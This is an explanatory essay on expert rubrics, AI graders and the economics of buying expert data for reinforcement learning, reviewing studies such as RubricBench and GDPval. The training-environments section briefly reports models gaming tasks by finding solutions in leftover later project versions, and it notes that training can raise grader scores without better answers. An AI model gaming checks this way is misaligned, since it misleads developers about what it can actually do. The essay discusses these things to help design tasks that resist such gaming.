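An expert can sometimes write one rubric for many questions. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard used a single rubric to train a model on tens of thousands of questions. The model rewrites a user's question into a search query that should find better documents.

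Experts reviewed 100 rewritten queries and the documents each retrieved, graded the results 0, 1 or 2, and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria with fixed weights: keeping the user's meaning (35%), naming the important people, places and dates (25%), being specific (25%), and being a clean, single-line query (15%). An AI grader scored each criterion from 0 to 2. Before training, the researchers checked that its scores agreed with the experts' grades, but they used the same 100 examples that had produced the criteria, which makes the check easier to pass.

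The final reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found documents containing the answer. Training covered about 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each, or roughly 632,000 rewrites in total. That is more than 6,000 rewrites for every example the experts graded.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how often each type of reward gave the eight rewrites different scores. When all eight score the same, GRPO learns nothing from the question. Suppose the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds with probability p. The chance that all G attempts get the same score is

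p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If each of eight independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all eight fail is 43%. The rewards the researchers tested differed far more than this example might suggest.

| Reward | Groups with different scores | Answer found in top three documents |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
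| Graded search results plus rubric (15% of the reward) | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Most of the improvement in telling the rewrites apart came from grading the search results on a finer scale, which raised the share of useful groups from 6.5% to 41.4%. The experts' rubric added only about three points more. But the finer scale alone produced queries no better than the user's original question. Adding the rubric improved the search by about two percentage points, and raising its weight to 30% or 45% barely changed the results. Two other AI graders, which had no part in the training and did not see the rubric, also gave slightly higher marks to the answers written from the documents found.

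The paper's main claim is an improvement of up to 6% over the hit-or-miss reward, which made the search worse than no rewriting at all. The hit-or-miss run also lacked a feature that replaced useless groups with new ones during training. The two-point gain from adding the rubric is a fairer measure of what the experts contributed.

Although the researchers had financial services in mind, they tested the method on Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions people typed into Google. Judging those queries takes much less expertise than judging a search about pension rules, so 100 examples might not be enough for a specialist field.

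### Training environments

Much professional work ends in a changed spreadsheet, patient record or set of files. To practice such work, a model needs a training environment, which is a simulated workplace or piece of software where it can click, type, search and run programs. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. They distinguish the environment, meaning the software and its contents, from the tasks inside it, which each consist of an instruction and a grader. In an imitation of Excel, for example, the instruction might be to make a table of revenue by region, and the grader would be a program that compares the result with a reference solution. One such environment can hold hundreds of tasks.

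Engineers build the software. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost around $300,000. Experts design the tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what earns a reward, and sometimes grade the model's work.

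In a legal example from Foody's talk, lawyers from large firms describe a scenario based on a project they have worked on and outline all the emails, messages and documents it would involve. Models help write the documents, which then go into copies of Google's office software. In one task, a model must work out a company's maximum liability under an oil and petroleum law from facts spread across the files. The lawyers write a rubric for grading the answer.

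A medical version could begin with the patient who takes lisinopril. A doctor designing the task might add a diuretic from another clinic to the patient's record, along with a three-month-old blood test that shows poor kidney function. In the instruction, the doctor would write only that the patient wants something for a sore knee. When the model finishes, a program could check that the record contains no order for ibuprofen, that any new painkiller has a safe dose, and that the patient's other prescriptions are unchanged. It could also check the log to see whether the model opened the blood test, which would catch a model that avoided ibuprofen by luck. An AI grader with a rubric could then judge whether the model's note explained the decision.

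PhysicianBench, a set of 100 tasks in electronic health records, uses programs to verify the state of the record and rubrics to assess the reasoning and documentation. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports 670 checkpoints across the tasks.

Checking a single end state leaves room for cheating. On coding tasks, models have found the solution in later versions of the project that the designers forgot to remove. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important quality of a task. Mercor has the model try a new task ten times, then software and people check whether the scores match the quality of the work. When they don't match, someone has to fix the rubric or the environment. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

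According to Foody, training GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 of these office tasks raised its score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The computing cost about $500,000. Mercor created both the tasks and the test, so the score may partly reflect familiarity with Mercor's style of task. However, Foody says the model also improved on tests without such files.

### Why vendors pay for problems that models fail

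Experts are often paid only for problems the model struggles to solve. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a research engineer who writes as circe describes how this worked for a friend, a student of mathematics and philosophy. The friend wrote problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale, at an advertised $50 an hour. Each problem needed a single, definite answer. The model tried to solve it step by step, and the student found the first incorrect line and corrected it. The model then continued from there, usually needing as many as three or four corrections. The student was not paid for the time spent writing a problem if the model solved it quickly.

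Reinforcement learning needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and the rule makes the worker responsible for supplying them. Vendors describe the desired difficulty differently. Chakra, which sells training tasks, says that AI companies expect models to pass less than 30% of the time when given five tries. Foody prefers tasks that the model fails on its first attempt but solves once or twice in 16 attempts.

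Some buyers accept even harder problems. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the model has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Hard problems therefore need a lot of computing power, but they remain useful for longer as the model improves. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

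A problem that the model never solves might be impossible or have a wrong answer key. Vendors can rule this out by asking a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer, but they then pay for more expert time on the problems that took the most effort to write.

Rubrics relax the requirement somewhat because they give partial credit. None of the three ibuprofen answers was perfect, but they earned different scores, so the model could learn from them. A rubric stops being useful when all the answers meet the same criteria, which can happen if the expert writes only obvious ones.

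Developers are willing to pay for difficult tasks partly because a useless task also wastes the computing spent on it. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Mechanize, a company that sells tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each one. Its essay *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* uses the example of a model that makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), for a total of 32 million tokens. Mechanize has an obvious interest in arguing for expensive tasks, but if its estimate is even roughly right, a developer that saves $500 by buying a poor task can waste several times as much on computing.

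### How AI graders can raise demand for experts

At Mercor's average pay of $95 an hour, a rubric that takes ten hours to write costs $950. If training returns to the task five times and the model makes 64 attempts each time, the AI grader marks 320 answers with that rubric. A doctor who needed ten minutes per answer would take about 53 hours to mark them, and training would have to wait after every batch.

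In this example, the AI grader reduces the expert work for a fixed number of tasks from 53 hours to ten. Demand for experts grows only if developers then order more than about five times as many tasks. This is plausible because each task now costs much less to use, and training on this scale would hardly be practical if doctors had to mark every answer.

*Feeding the machine* cites people in the data industry who say that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours of expert work. Foody says that some developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. These figures all come from people who sell the work or are close to those who do, but they fit the growth in Mercor's revenue.

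Developers also have a lot of computing power to use. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic, a smaller company, had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments. With budgets that large, a shortage of good tasks can limit training more than their cost does.

However, the same reuse can reduce the need for experts. Vendors sell some tasks to several developers, so each developer doesn't have to commission its own. Two founders interviewed by Barber and Denain said an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much. Rubrics can also cover more than one question. *Health-SCORE* (2026), from researchers at the health company Optum, proposes reusable medical criteria as a cheaper alternative to writing a new rubric for every case. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, every question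 uses the same template, and physicians review draft criteria instead of writing their own.

Such reuse is more practical when the tasks are similar. Bansal and colleagues needed only four criteria because a good search query has much the same qualities whatever the subject. Advice about ibuprofen has much less in common with advice about an unresponsive neighbor, and in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, generic criteria were a poor substitute for specific ones. A developer might therefore need only one rubric for search queries but thousands for medical advice.

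## Where AI graders match human experts and where they fall short

AI feedback can supervise a task if training on it produces a model at least as good as training on competent human feedback would. An independent standard has to decide which model is better, for example a panel of experts who took no part in the training and do not know which model wrote which answer. If Q is a model's score by that standard, the condition is

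Q(model trained on AI feedback) ≥ Q(model trained on competent human feedback),

where both models start from the same point and practice on the same tasks. The human feedback has to be competent because matching careless people proves little. The standard has to be independent because training raises a model's score with its own grader even when the answers get no better.

Most studies measure how often an AI grader and a person reach the same verdict on the same answer, but high agreement does not guarantee good training. Suppose a pharmacist and two AI graders each mark 100 answers about medicines as acceptable or not. The first grader disagrees with the pharmacist on 10 answers, each time by approving a confident answer with the wrong dose. The second disagrees on 25 answers, in no particular pattern. Training with the first grader would push a model toward confident wrong doses, because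 the grader would reward them. The second grader's errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, so it might well produce the better model.

Researchers measure agreement anyway because testing AI feedback directly is so expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on professional work, and an expert needed more than an hour to compare two pieces of it. The study collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. If experts made these one at a time, judging a single model would take about 2,000 hours and cost roughly $190,000 at Mercor's average pay. A direct test of AI feedback would also require training the model twice and paying experts for the human feedback. An agreement study needs only a set of answers that experts have already marked.

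### Early success with everyday judgments

The results of Constitutional AI were hard to interpret because crowdworkers had labeled the older data under different instructions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used three tasks for which OpenAI and Anthropic had already published human preferences: summarizing Reddit posts, being helpful in conversation, and avoiding harm in conversation. They showed the same pairs of answers to PaLM 2 Large, one of Google's language models, and asked it to explain its reasoning and then choose. They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models tend to favor an answer for its position.

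Researchers trained a separate reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2. People judged the results.

| Verdict of the human judges | Starting model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply better than the starting model's | | 64% | 63% |
| Reply harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

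When judges compared the two trained models, they preferred the one trained on AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither result differed significantly from an even split. Both models wrote longer answers than the starting model, which can sway judges, but they still beat it after the researchers corrected for length. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

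This experiment nearly meets the full definition, since people rather than the AI grader judged the outcome. But the human feedback required only everyday competence. Most adults can tell which of two summaries of a Reddit post is better, while judging a medical or legal answer requires more expertise.

The grader did not have to be stronger than the model it trained. When the smallest PaLM 2 supplied the labels for its own training, judges preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, close to the 71% achieved with the large grader. Lee and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a small PaLM 2 that scored each answer during training. This worked at least as well, with win rates of 74% for summaries and 66% for helpful replies. One reason may be that a reward model learns from answers the model wrote before training and becomes less reliable as those answers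 change.

Mixing human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone, though the researchers thought that other ways of combining them might. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review of the field, describes a later method by Xia and colleagues that combines plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones, with mathematical guarantees about recovering what people prefer. For example, if an AI grader overrates long answers by a consistent amount, a few hundred human labels are enough to estimate the error and correct it in the rest of the AI labels. The review concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue, but that many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality.

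### AI graders compared with professionals

Most of the evidence from expert fields comes from studies that measure agreement between AI graders and human experts, and most of these test whether a grader can apply a criterion that someone has already written. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, uses 29,511 verdicts that OpenAI published with HealthBench. For each one, two to five physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians mark answers to them. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a paper from the data vendor Handshake, used ProfBench, a test that covers finance, consulting and science. Patwardhan and colleagues instead tested whether a grader could choose between two complete pieces of work without a rubric.

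| Study | What the grader decided | AI grader | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MeditronFO* | Whether an answer meets a HealthBench criterion | F1 of 0.698 | F1 of 0.672 between physicians |
| Hisada and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion adapted for Japan | F1 of 0.795 to 0.851 | F1 of 0.756 between physicians |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a ProfBench criterion | 72.5% agreement with experts | 64.0% between non-experts and experts |
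| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which of two pieces of work is better | 66% agreement with experts | 71% between experts |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a grader passes answers it should fail or fails answers it should pass. The figures in different rows are not comparable because the tasks and measures differ.

When given a written criterion, AI graders perform about as well as an individual professional. *MeditronFO* makes the fairest comparison because it scores the grader and each physician against the same labels from individual physicians. The grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B, agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, even though it is small enough to run on a single powerful computer. However, these results concern criteria that many conversations share, so they are weaker evidence of how well a grader applies a criterion written for one unusual patient.

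The nine graders that Hisada and colleagues tested all appear to beat the physicians, but the comparison favors the graders. The researchers scored them against final verdicts, which a group that included physicians had settled after discussing every disagreement. They scored the two physicians only against each other, so a mistake by either one counted as a disagreement. The physicians gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time. If each of them matches the final verdict with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, then

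a² + (1 − a)² = 0.756,

which gives a of about 0.86. On those assumptions, each physician would have matched the final verdicts about as well as the best AI graders did.

The strongest models were not clearly the best graders. Alibaba's small open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.851, level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.850 and ahead of GPT-6.1-Sol at 0.795. Qwen did slightly worse when it reasoned before answering. A grader's errors on single criteria also add up differently when a program combines its judgments into a score for the whole answer. On a scale where 1 is full marks, Qwen's scores were off by 0.144 on average and GPT-6.1-Sol's by 0.261. The physicians' scores differed from each other by 0.235.

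Applying a criterion can take expertise. On a sample of 367 ProfBench criteria, people without the relevant training agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time, not far above the roughly 50% expected by chance. GPT-5 mini, an inexpensive model, reached 72.5%. Tkachenko and colleagues do not compare experts with one another on these criteria, so the result shows that the model did better than laypeople but not whether it grades as well as professionals.

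Two graders can both agree well with physicians and still give different rewards. When Gemma-4-31B graded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.9 points higher on all of HealthBench than in OpenAI's published results, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader. It scored 11.6 points higher on the hardest conversations and 6.4 points lower on the shared criteria. Some of the difference may come from the answers, since the model had to answer the questions again. But subtracting a fixed amount from the scores cannot correct the gap, because its direction changes with the type of criterion. A developer who switched graders might therefore train a model toward somewhat different behavior.

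The professionals in GDPval had a less structured job. They compared spreadsheets, slide decks and other work from tasks that take an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI trained a grader to imitate their choices, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. That figure leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. Some required the internet or programming languages other than Python, and the grader also struggled with sounds other than speech. Better tools would fix much of this. The grader dates from 2025, when GPT-5 was among the strongest models, so a current model would probably do better. Patwardhan and colleagues did not consider their grader a full substitute for experts.

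A grader can mark each criterion in a rubric accurately and still produce a total that doesn't reflect the quality of the answer. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a test of legal work in which rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.150 with the ranking of the answers by quality, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Comparing the answers in pairs gave a correlation of 0.908. A rubric can list ten things that every competent memo contains and leave out what makes one memo better than another. Whether AI feedback can supervise such work therefore depends heavily on who writes the rubric.

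### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Of these medical studies, the training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues comes closest to the definition. Training with model-written rubrics produced about as good a model as training with physicians' rubrics when the model writing them could see a reference answer, and a slightly worse one when it could not. The final test was only partly independent of the training, though. Physicians wrote the test criteria, but they were applied by GPT-4o-mini, which had also given the rewards during training. A difference that only a physician would notice might not have shown up in the scores.

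*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap on difficult comparisons. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers, covering general conversation, programming, science, following instructions and safety, for which people had already chosen the better answer. The researchers kept pairs likely to mislead a grader, for example because the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, looked better organized or sounded more confident. Annotators then wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Each AI judge chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with the annotators' rubric.

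| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | The annotators' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

AI judges using their own rubrics chose correctly only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. With criteria written by people, the same judges were right more than 80% of the time. Sampling more rubrics did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many it sampled, but reached 75.4% with only two of the annotators' criteria per request. The automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria that people considered essential, and more than half of the criteria these methods produced matched none of the essential ones.

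The shortfall is larger in these numbers than in ordinary training because the researchers selected pairs that fool AI judges. During reinforcement learning, many of the answers a model writes are plainly better or worse than others, and a grader can tell them apart even with a mediocre rubric. But a bad rubric can make a grader less accurate. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's accuracy on another set of difficult comparisons fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used simple model-written rubrics.

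Tkachenko and colleagues tried to improve on simple prompting. Their system has GPT-5.1 write five rubrics for a task and tests them on answers from a strong and a weak model. For each criterion, it computes

edge = (share of strong answers that meet it) − (share of weak answers that meet it).

If four of five strong answers about ibuprofen ask about kidney disease and one of three weak answers does, the criterion's edge is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. A clearly negative edge suggests that a criterion rewards the wrong thing, so the system deletes it. To find gaps, the system has a model write an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric, asks a reviewer model what is still missing, and adds criteria for the omissions.

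The researchers used the finished rubrics to rank answers from eight models and compared the rankings with those from experts' rubrics. The average correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best of the other automatic methods they tried. It was highest in finance and law, at 0.52, where the system could also read an expert's step-by-step reasoning, and lowest for health questions and consumer advice, at about 0.39. How far the system falls short of an expert is unclear, because the researchers did not report how well two experts' rubrics would agree. Most of the eight models were strong, so even small differences between rubrics could change their order.

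The rubrics were useful in training despite the moderate agreement. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved its score on physicians' criteria by 20.5% after training with the rubrics on about 1,200 health questions. It also outscored the same model trained with the next-best automatic method, including when two other AI graders marked the answers. The experiment did not include a model trained on the physicians' own rubrics, so it does not show whether expert rubrics would have produced a better one. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve automatic rubrics. Handshake earns money from such reviews, but its researchers also had a reason to present their automatic system favorably.

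Hisada and colleagues tested this kind of collaboration with a more recent model, GPT-5.5, which searched Japanese medical sources and proposed adaptations of HealthBench's criteria. Specialists decided what to keep. They adopted 80.7% of the model's proposals and rewrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians then reviewed the results without knowing whether the model or a specialist had written each criterion. At least one of them objected to 5.0% of the adopted model drafts and 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites.

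Physicians, however, had already chosen the questions, criteria and points, and GPT-5.5 was told to keep the structure and points unchanged. The specialists and reviewers split criteria that combined several requirements, removed duplicates and changed some of the points. The study shows that a current model can revise an expert's rubric for another country with little correction, which is easier than deciding what a rubric should contain.

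The experiments suggest that models write adequate rubrics when they start from an expert's answer or criteria, and do worse when they have to work out an unstated requirement. No experiment trained one of the strongest current models on both kinds of rubric and asked professionals to judge the result. That comparison would matter most to the companies that buy expert work.

### What an AI grader can lack

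AI feedback still falls short when the grader lacks a correct answer, a written standard, private facts, or the authority to choose between values. Experiments have measured the effect of missing answers and standards, but the claims about private facts and authority rest mainly on argument.

#### A correct answer

In the bicarbonate question that Gunjal and colleagues used, the safe first dose is much smaller than the one the formula gives. A grader with the reference answer only has to check for the smaller dose, while one without it needs the medical knowledge that correcting the acidity of the patient's blood too quickly is dangerous. If the grader without the reference answer would recommend the formula's full dose itself, it will probably reward a model for doing the same.

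In one experiment on health conversations, training with an AI grader that had no rubric worked less well than training with physicians' rubrics, but showing the grader a reference answer closed most of the gap. Rubrics also made up for some of the knowledge that weaker graders lacked. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with graders of different sizes, the smallest grader, Qwen-7B, produced the worst model without rubrics, but with them its model nearly matched those trained with larger graders.

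The size of this shortfall depends on the grader. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one would know the right answer to many more medical questions. The problem remains when the grader cannot solve the task itself and has not been given a solution.

AI judges also make errors when they are given a correct standard. In RubricBench, the best judges chose the wrong answer about 15% of the time with the annotators' rubrics. In one case, a user needed a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The judge detected that one answer lacked the complete function but preferred that answer for its better explanation. The rubric listed the complete function as essential, but the judge treated it as one merit among several. Some of the 15% may also reflect real ambiguity about which answer is better.

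#### A written standard

Another RubricBench request reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". A competent financial adviser would ask what interest rate to assume, because the total depends on it. The annotators' rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumes 3% and calculates a total passes, while one that asks for the rate fails because it doesn't give a number.

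The same thing happened with a request for a program that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The annotators wanted the answer to admit that covering every case is unrealistic and to say which cases it handles. The model instead wrote criteria about programming tools that the user had never mentioned. In both examples, the model could have understood the missing requirement, and AI judges applied such requirements well once somebody had written them down. But the model failed to recognize that the requirement mattered more than the details it listed.

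A little human input may help automatic methods a lot. Of those that Zhang and colleagues compared, the one that started from a short list of general criteria written by people recovered the most human criteria.

RubricBench consists mostly of everyday requests. Professions probably have more unwritten standards than everyday conversation does, such as what makes a senior lawyer distrust a contract that contains every required clause. But GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words. Its 66% agreement is therefore weak evidence about the work where this shortfall would probably be greatest.

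#### Facts private to a workplace

Suppose a law firm has promised a client that it will never accept a contract without a limit on the client's liability, and the only record of the promise is a partner's email. A model reviews a draft contract for that client and approves it, although the draft contains no limit. Without seeing the email, an AI grader could give the review full marks, and so could an experienced lawyer hired by a data vendor to grade it. Even a grader with general legal expertise needs access to the firm's files or to someone who works there to catch the mistake.

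Bansal and colleagues similarly argue that, in financial services, judging a search query can depend on an institution's own terminology. Their experiment does not test this because it used general-knowledge questions. GDPval does not test it either, because its tasks supply the full context and exclude confidential personal data and companies' own software. There is still a strong case that AI graders fall short here, since no grader can check an answer against a fact it cannot learn.

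Local facts are much less of a problem when they are public. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. When Hisada and colleagues translated the conversation into Japanese without changing that requirement, none of 54 answers from 18 models met it. After they replaced the Brazilian numbers with 119, Japan's ambulance number, 48 of the same 54 answers met the requirement. The AI grader had applied the criterion it was given both times. GPT-5.5 could find facts like this with a web search, but a search would not have turned up the partner's email.

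#### Authority to choose between values

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer patients' questions at night, and a patient who takes lisinopril asks about feeling slightly dizzy on standing up. Sending every such patient to the emergency department would catch a few serious cases, but it would frighten many people who are in no danger and lengthen the wait for others. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide how many points an answer loses for missing a serious case and how many for raising a false alarm. Medical knowledge can help estimate how often each will happen, but it can't settle how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one serious case.

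A model could suggest reasonable numbers, perhaps better ones than a tired committee would. The hospital would still have to approve them, because it answers to patients and regulators for the consequences. A doctor working for a data vendor has no authority to decide for the hospital either. This argument is about responsibility, so measuring how well graders agree with physicians could not confirm or refute it.

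RubricBench contains about 80 pairs on safety, many of which depend on whether the model should refuse a request. With rubrics written by models, AI judges agreed with the human choice in only 25% to 39% of these pairs. With the annotators' rubrics, which stated when to refuse, agreement rose to between 89% and 95%. The judges could apply a refusal policy when given one, but without instructions the models wrote policies that differed from what people wanted.

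## Whether spending on experts shows a gap in AI feedback

AI feedback costs a small fraction of what experts charge, yet AI developers keep buying more expert work. One natural explanation is that AI feedback can't do what the experts do. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies would use AI feedback wherever it gave equal value for less money.
2. They keep buying expert work.
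3. What they buy is supervision, meaning judgments of a model's output or standards for judging it.
4. The judgment they buy is human.

Therefore, some tasks lie beyond AI feedback.

Experiments also support the conclusion, as they have found AI graders making mistakes when they lack a correct answer or a written standard. But such experiments are expensive and cover few fields. If the argument from spending worked, anyone could find the limits of AI feedback by looking at what developers pay for.

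The premise that developers keep buying expert work is the easiest to confirm. Vendors' sales have roughly doubled since 2025, and higher pay explains little of the growth. Top rates have risen. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), while in late 2025 Foody put Mercor's maximum at $200. But Mercor's average rose only from about $85 to $90. Over the same period its payments to contractors rose from more than $1.5 million a day, the figure in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, to more than $4 million. At those average rates, the experts' hours rose from about 18,000 a day to about 44,000.

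### How much experts cost compared with computing

Premise 1 holds only if developers care about the saving. How much they care depends partly on how the cost of experts compares with their other costs, especially computing.

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing. They divided the combined 2024 revenue of the main labeling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, by the computing cost of training that year's top models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B. If experts really cost three times as much as computing, developers would have a strong reason to look for a cheaper substitute.

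However, the ratio compares revenue from all of the vendors' customers, whichever models they were building, with the computing cost of only the final training run of each model counted. Zhu and Kang state that they left out the cost of building data centers and of the research that comes before a final run.

That research uses most of the computing. Epoch AI estimates, based on documents shown to investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. One of the biggest final runs of the period produced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying these figures gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion, and even the high end is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

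The ratio reverses when the denominator is all research computing. Scale and Surge together took in about $1.9 billion from all their customers in 2024, well under half of what OpenAI alone spent on research computing.

Zhu and Kang also looked at MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model whose reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, human labeling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. But that hypothetical $14 million is a tenth of the $142 million MiniMax spent on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of the company's stock market filing.

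| Spending on data | Computing cost | Data as a multiple of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling companies' revenue, 2024 | Final runs of the top models of 2024 | 3.1 |
| Revenue of Scale and Surge, 2024 | OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | 0.4 |
| MiniMax-M1's samples, at $100 each | The model's reinforcement learning run | 28 |
| MiniMax-M1's samples, at $100 each | MiniMax's research computing over nine months | 0.1 |
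| Latest annual sales of five vendors, up to $6.8 billion | OpenAI's planned training costs for 2026 | 0.2 |

The last row uses a plan, reported by The Decoder, for OpenAI to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. The 0.2 figure is far too high for OpenAI itself, because it would be right only if OpenAI were the only customer of all five vendors.

Company accounts also limit what developers can have spent on experts. Of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in expenses for 2025, about $6.8 billion went to computing. The remaining $2.9 billion had to cover everything else, including salaries, offices and outside data. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). That is about as much as the company spent on everything in 2025, although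 some of it pays for serving customers.

Zhu and Kang also found that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. If total labeling revenue had grown 88-fold, it would have been only about $20 million in 2023, which is far too little for an industry that already included Scale. The figure is more likely an average of the companies' separate growth rates, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that Mercor accounts for most of it.

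### What a small share does to the first premise

A buyer has little reason to economize on something that makes up a small part of a large budget, especially if a mistake could spoil the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $20 billion a year on research computing and $1 billion on expert work. AI feedback could replace half of the expert work at a hundredth of the price. Switching would save $495 million, or 2.4% of the total. If p is the chance that the switch makes the next model noticeably worse, and L is what a worse model would cost in lost sales and repeated training, keeping the experts makes sense when

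p × L > $495 million.

If L is $10 billion, a 5% chance of harm is enough to justify paying the experts. The developer would keep paying them even if it were almost 95% sure that AI feedback would do just as well. Its spending would therefore be evidence of only a small doubt about AI feedback, and the argument depends on a much larger one.

Half a billion dollars is still a lot of money, and developers have shown that they will replace people when they can. They have already given AI graders most of the work of applying a standard. Companies can also spend less by cutting pay. Futurism reports that Mercor dismissed thousands of data labelers and then hired them back for a similar project at considerably lower rates.

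Buyers are also starting to check what they get. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), model developers now calculate the return on the data they buy and run ablations, in which they compare models trained with and without a dataset. Some have blacklisted vendors whose data was a mess. A developer that runs these checks regularly will eventually notice if cheap AI feedback works as well as an expensive order. So the first premise is probably close to true for large, repeated purchases of the same kind of data. It is much less certain for a first order in a new field, when nobody has run the comparison yet.

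Chinese developers make a useful test because they have less money, and a purchase by a company on a tight budget is better evidence that the data is hard to replace than the same purchase by OpenAI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Even so, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, an average of $83 million each. MiniMax spent only $86 million on everything other than computing and staff in the first nine months of 2025, so larger companies must account for most of the $500 million, or spending has risen steeply since then.

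### Rivalry and contract terms

One reason developers buy expert data, regardless of whether a model could produce it, is to keep up with rivals. A developer that doesn't buy a set of 10,000 legal tasks can't know whether its rivals did. If they did, it may find out only when their next model is better at law.

Companies also pay experts to keep data away from rivals. Barber and Denain report that exclusive deals cost four to five times the ordinary price, so 75% to 80% of the money pays for exclusivity and the rest for what the expert wrote. Huxiu also reports that some companies buy out datasets for exclusive use, and that some buy questions to raise their scores on public tests. A higher score can attract customers and investors even if the model has learned little that is useful to them.

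OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, and this ban covers grades used as rewards in training. If a smaller company's own model grades legal contracts poorly and one of these companies' models grades them well, the smaller company can't use the better grader without breaking the terms, so it may hire lawyers instead. Its spending would show a gap in its own model, even though another company's AI feedback could replace the lawyers.

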